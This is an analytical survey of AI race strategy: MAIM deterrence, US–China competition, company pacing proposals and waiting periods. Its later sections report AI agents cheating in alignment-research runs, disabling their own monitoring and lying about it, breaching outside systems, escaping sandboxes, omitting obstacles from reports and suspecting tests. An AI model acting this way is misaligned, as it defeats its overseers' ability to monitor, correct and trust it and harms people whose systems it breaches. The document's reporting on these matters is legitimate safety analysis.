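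If one country learns, through spies or hacking, that its rival is close to superintelligence, it has reason to fear that the rival might use the system to dominate it or might lose control of the system. It would therefore sabotage the project, first by covertly damaging training runs, then by launching cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally by bombing the data centres. A rival that expects this should be deterred from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the superpowers are already in this position, whether or not they have announced it.

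MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Unlike a nuclear power, which can retaliate after an attack, a country that relies on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must recognise the danger in time.

Spies can probably find a large data centre, but they will find it much harder to see what happens inside. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two countries may judge the balance of power differently. An algorithmic breakthrough might not show up in satellite pictures. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that spies can watch people as well as buildings, and thousands of people work on these projects. If the labs are as badly penetrated by spies as *America's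 Superintelligence Project* claims, China may already see a good deal. The security that protects a lead in Aschenbrenner's plan would also keep a rival from seeing US progress, and the rival might then attack on a guess.

Inspection could reduce the guesswork. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026), by two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. But both governments would have to agree to this, which is also the main difficulty with a treaty.

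Sabotage might also fail. A country could spread its training over many sites, keep backup copies of its models or put its chips underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that an underground data centre for the largest projects would take several years longer to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a rival could sabotage it during construction or threaten other targets. This is a good argument against bunkers but a weaker one against dispersal and backups. An attack after training has finished may achieve little, because copies of the model can survive elsewhere. Even a timely attack may only cause a delay, as in *AI 2027*, where American cyberattacks slow China down but do not stop it.

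The most serious risk is escalation. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an act of war between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments agree in advance on how each would respond at each step of an escalation, and build data centres far from cities to limit deaths. It also argues that a country facing permanent domination would be tempted to attack with or without an official doctrine.

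Patell and Guest report wide disagreement about how likely such preventive attacks are, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. If the sceptics are right, war is less likely, but the threat of attack also does less to deter countries from racing. Hatz describes a proposal for countries to threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks their AI infrastructure. If that threat were believable, a country could race with less fear of attack.

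Even if MAIM works, the standoff it produces is not a safe end state, because neither side learns how to build superintelligence safely unless it uses the time to work on that problem. The threat of sabotage is probably more useful as pressure for an agreement, since two countries that fear it both gain from proving that they are not racing. *AI 2040*'s plan to build data centres within a rival's reach uses a similar threat, but with both sides' consent.

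### What the US government means by winning

Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the Biden administration thought the United States could lead an AI race but not necessarily finish it. The administration restricted chip exports and promoted safety rules at home. The Trump administration thinks it can win, and subtitled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". The plan supports research on understanding and controlling AI, and government testing of frontier models for security risks, but it does not set a point at which American companies would slow down.

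Trump has treated safety measures as a possible threat to the lead. In May 2026 he postponed an order on AI oversight, saying that he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China (JBizNews, *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute*). Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" from that September.

Officials have not agreed on what would end the race either. Werbach quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who wants as much as possible of the world's AI use to run on American models and hardware. That goal favours selling American technology abroad, even to some Chinese users, while a plan to stay years ahead in superintelligence would favour withholding it. Competition for market share can also continue indefinitely. So current policy covers the first half of Aschenbrenner's plan, getting ahead, but includes no plan for using the lead.

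### The dispute over racing China

One argument against racing is that the short lead leaves little time for safety. Another is that an American sprint could provoke the attack or the Chinese effort it is meant to guard against. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. Beijing might therefore treat a private company's breakthrough as a military threat. Even if the sprint succeeded, a project powerful enough to dominate China could also help its controllers dominate Americans.

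Defenders of racing reply that somebody will lead, and that it should not be a dictatorship. In an essay on what AI competition might look like in 2028, Anthropic argues that if authoritarian regimes led, they could shape the rules for AI and automate repression at scale. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with obedient AI soldiers and police could make his rule permanent. He says he wants to preserve societies that can correct their mistakes because nobody knows the right values, and not just because American values are better. This is a strong argument against letting China overtake the United States, but a weaker one against a mutual slowdown or safety rules that give up only a small part of the lead.

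*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the logic of racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race, both end up worse off than if neither had.

The payoffs change if racing also endangers the country that races. Suppose the added risk of war or loss of control lowers a racing country's payoff by 1.5 points. Racing alone is then worth 2.5 points, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If the rival is certain to race, racing still brings 0.5 points, compared with 0 for holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense in that case, but they doubt that China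 is certain to race and argue that American behaviour can influence its choice.

The evidence on China's intentions gives them some support. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But Chinese companies may have different goals from their government, and Beijing could change its mind quickly if it believed the United States was about to win.

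A country can compete with a rival and negotiate with it at the same time. Beall (2025) argued in House testimony that the United States should out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that nobody can win a race to superintelligence. He recommended a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and possibly a deal if each side could verify what the other was doing.

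## Careful companies and better safeguards, without a halt

Treaties and national strategies need governments to act. Many people at the AI companies think that careful developers could greatly reduce the risk even if governments do little. Their plan is to build powerful AI with imperfect but improving safeguards, then use it to make stronger AI safe. In 2026, some of them concluded that they would also have to slow down.

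### The race to the top

Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic on the theory that one careful company could change a whole industry. He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that such a company can publish safety techniques for others to copy and tell the public what it learns about the risks. It can also attract good staff by behaving responsibly, which pushes competitors to do the same. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

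Amodei admits that although a company has the most influence when it leads, leading also speeds up everyone else. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so getting others to copy them does little to make up for a faster race to superintelligence. Amodei's recruiting stories are decent evidence that companies imitate each other, but not that the practices they imitate are good enough.

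Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He readily says that he is not neutral. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rates humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10, but he sees roughly a 50% chance that things go well even if people stay reckless.

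Karnofsky thinks that several AI developers prefer the race, because they do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. He therefore denies that the race is a coordination problem such as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would rather slow down together. He expects that these developers would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, and that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry.

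He says that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause and demand a strong safety case before going further. He also sees no way to make the risk really low without government rules. In the meantime, he wants companies to develop safety measures cheap enough that competitors will adopt them. His model is the campaign for cage-free eggs, in which animal welfare groups achieved more by pressing food companies for pledges than by seeking a ban on factory farming.

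### Success without dignity

Karnofsky's blog post *Success without dignity* describes how a world that handles AI badly might still avoid takeover. It starts with AI about as capable as people. Some of these systems might have bad aims, but so do plenty of people, and most of those people do useful work because they have no chance of taking over the world. Fairly simple measures might keep such AI in check. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and examine the models' internal activity.

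Developers would then use this AI to work on the harder problem of superintelligence. A million copies working at ten times human speed for three months would do 2.5 million person-years of work. They might find a reliable alignment method, or produce evidence of danger so clear that governments step in. They might also invent ways to enforce agreements and catch rogue AI.

Karnofsky considers three objections. AI might advance past human level before anyone gets much use out of it. It might be unable to reach human level without acquiring dangerous ambitions. Or a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even though aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He thinks each objection is less than 50% likely to be right, but that together they are a serious problem. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, there would be only a 22% chance (0.6^3) that all three were wrong. He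 claims only that the chance of avoiding takeover in a careless world is better than 10%.

By 2025 Karnofsky had become somewhat more hopeful about the technology, though less so about society's response. By then, researchers had spent over two years with models capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways but too weak to get away with much. His even odds still imply much more danger than the 7% takeover risk Greenblatt gave for ten years of international cooperation.

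### Using AI to align AI

The major AI companies all plan to use AI for alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much of this work AI can already do. They chose ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, try each one on a small model for about half an hour, and build on whatever worked.

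The best methods improved the models' scores for all ten failures on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers tackled. The comparison favored the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by hiding a step that broke the rules.

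Much of alignment research has no score like the ones for those ten failures. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this is where the plan could go wrong. Developers cannot safely test a superintelligence by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much the combined results prove.

That judgement is easy to get wrong. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three miss it 0.1% of the time, but if they share a blind spot, the figure could be as high as 10%. Copies of one AI share their weights and training, so they are likely to share blind spots. Training AI on human approval makes this worse, because it removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. A company could therefore sincerely believe that a misaligned model is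 safe even if no AI had tried to deceive it. Chen and colleagues accept that such tasks are more dangerous to automate, and chose measurable failures partly for this reason.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, is fairly optimistic about the basic idea, since police use cars and computers just as criminals do. In Wiblin's *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026), she worries more about whether there will be enough time and whether companies will follow through. She thinks there may be only about 12 months between the automation of AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence, and AI might get good at AI research before it is much use for safety. At the time of the interview, in October 2025, no company had committed to moving a specific share of its AI labour to protective work during those months, when the pressure to keep it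 on capabilities would be greatest.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that evidence from today's models will carry over to superintelligence. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he said the companies plan to train models to have good character, use models to supervise other models, and watch them closely. He thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are not yet superhuman.

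Irving and Amodei have disagreed about this since they worked together at OpenAI. Irving recalls that around 2018, Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to generalise to more good behaviour as it grew. Irving later worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot trained mainly to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Developers can fix a chatbot after such a failure, but they may not get a second chance with a superintelligence. Irving wants governments to slow development now. He told 80,000 Hours that an agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, could probably bring about a slowdown.

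### The turn to pacing in 2026

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked the leading labs to consider a coordinated pause or slowdown. The next month, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

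A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it, and Willison (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among 1,324 names. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories are asking for the ability to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now.

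Amodei went further in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The second is that the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved like a fanatical collective. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's hardware and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

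In his three-step plan, each company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Their support counts against Karnofsky's claim that most of the important players want to race, although a chief executive risks little by supporting a slowdown that nobody has yet imposed.

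In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training runs and releases. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build its successors. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

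OpenAI made a different proposal on November 30. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested gauging ability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

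Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. This shift could leave AI less safe overall. Karnofsky thinks that rewarding AI for success at long, open-ended tasks is the most likely way to teach it to seek power.

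### What binds anyone

Very little of this is binding. On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. The accord calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei described it as only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

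Anthropic has made some voluntary commitments. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and will try out a 14-day waiting period, but no law stops it from dropping either. The company also went public in November, so it now answers to outside shareholders if it gives up revenue for safety.

Companies that agree to slow down may also break the law, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Public statements look like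 weak evidence of a conspiracy, but the suit could still make companies nervous about discussing actual limits. A limit set by law would avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

### How much time a waiting period buys

The AI Futures Project has modelled how much these measures would delay AI progress. Lifland gives the median results:

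| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, delaying one large training run by six weeks puts off dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

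A simplified example shows why a waiting period does more. Suppose a company's current model doubles the speed of its research, and a new one would triple it. If the company must wait 75 days before it can use the new model, its researchers do 150 days' worth of ordinary work in that time instead of 225. Once they have the new model, they need 25 days to catch up. The company loses time again with every new model, and it loses more when the speedup from one model to the next is larger. If the next model raises the speed from three times to nine, the same waiting period delays the company by 50 days. The delay therefore keeps growing as AI does more of the research.

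The six-week training delay happens only once, and research continues in the meantime. The run then uses the better methods researchers found during the delay, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

Lifland stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain and that each is the middle of a wide range. The estimates also assume that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Amodei's version covers only significantly stronger models, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

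A waiting period might help safety more than these delays suggest. Amodei's rule forbids using the new model to improve capabilities, so safety researchers could apparently use it straight away and get a head start of two or three months. But Lifland thinks many years are needed, so he prefers a verified slowdown with China. Within the United States, he would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than have officials judge whether each model is safe enough, since nobody yet knows how to make that judgement reliably.

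### How well the safeguards are working

OpenAI has shown that a company will sometimes hold a model back. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble sticking to authorised tasks. Defenders of careful companies hope to see such decisions, although OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

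The company's record with its agents is worse. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

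These incidents partly support Karnofsky. People caught the agents before they did catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause training and Amodei to call for a slowdown. But Karnofsky's plan requires developers to control AI while it is roughly human-level, and agents that disable their own monitoring make that harder.

Newer models behave better in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios where Anthropic had deliberately weakened the barriers around it, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, though in two tests the newer model more often failed to mention obstacles that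 had blocked its work.

It is hard to know how much of this improvement would carry over to real use, because the models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one of its alignment tests. A model that suspects a test may still behave the same way outside it. Developers could check by reading the model's internal activity, but Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the tools for this are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The results are good evidence that developers can train away the bad behaviour they measure, but much weaker evidence of how a model would behave if it were sure that nobody was watching.

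### Trusting dispersed power

Some people would rather spread power widely than trust a few companies or governments to steer AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for defensive accelerationism, which means speeding up protective technologies that need no central control, such as vaccines and secure software. The main objection is that defence may not keep up with superintelligence, and Buterin has himself suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. Advocates of open-source AI want developers to publish their models' weights so that no small group can monopolise the technology, but developers cannot take the weights back if someone removes the safeguards. Effective accelerationists, such as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, want to build AI as fast as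 possible and rely on competition to fix the problems. Competition pushes companies to fix faults that customers notice, but it gives them little reason to fix a fault that stays hidden until AI is too powerful to correct.
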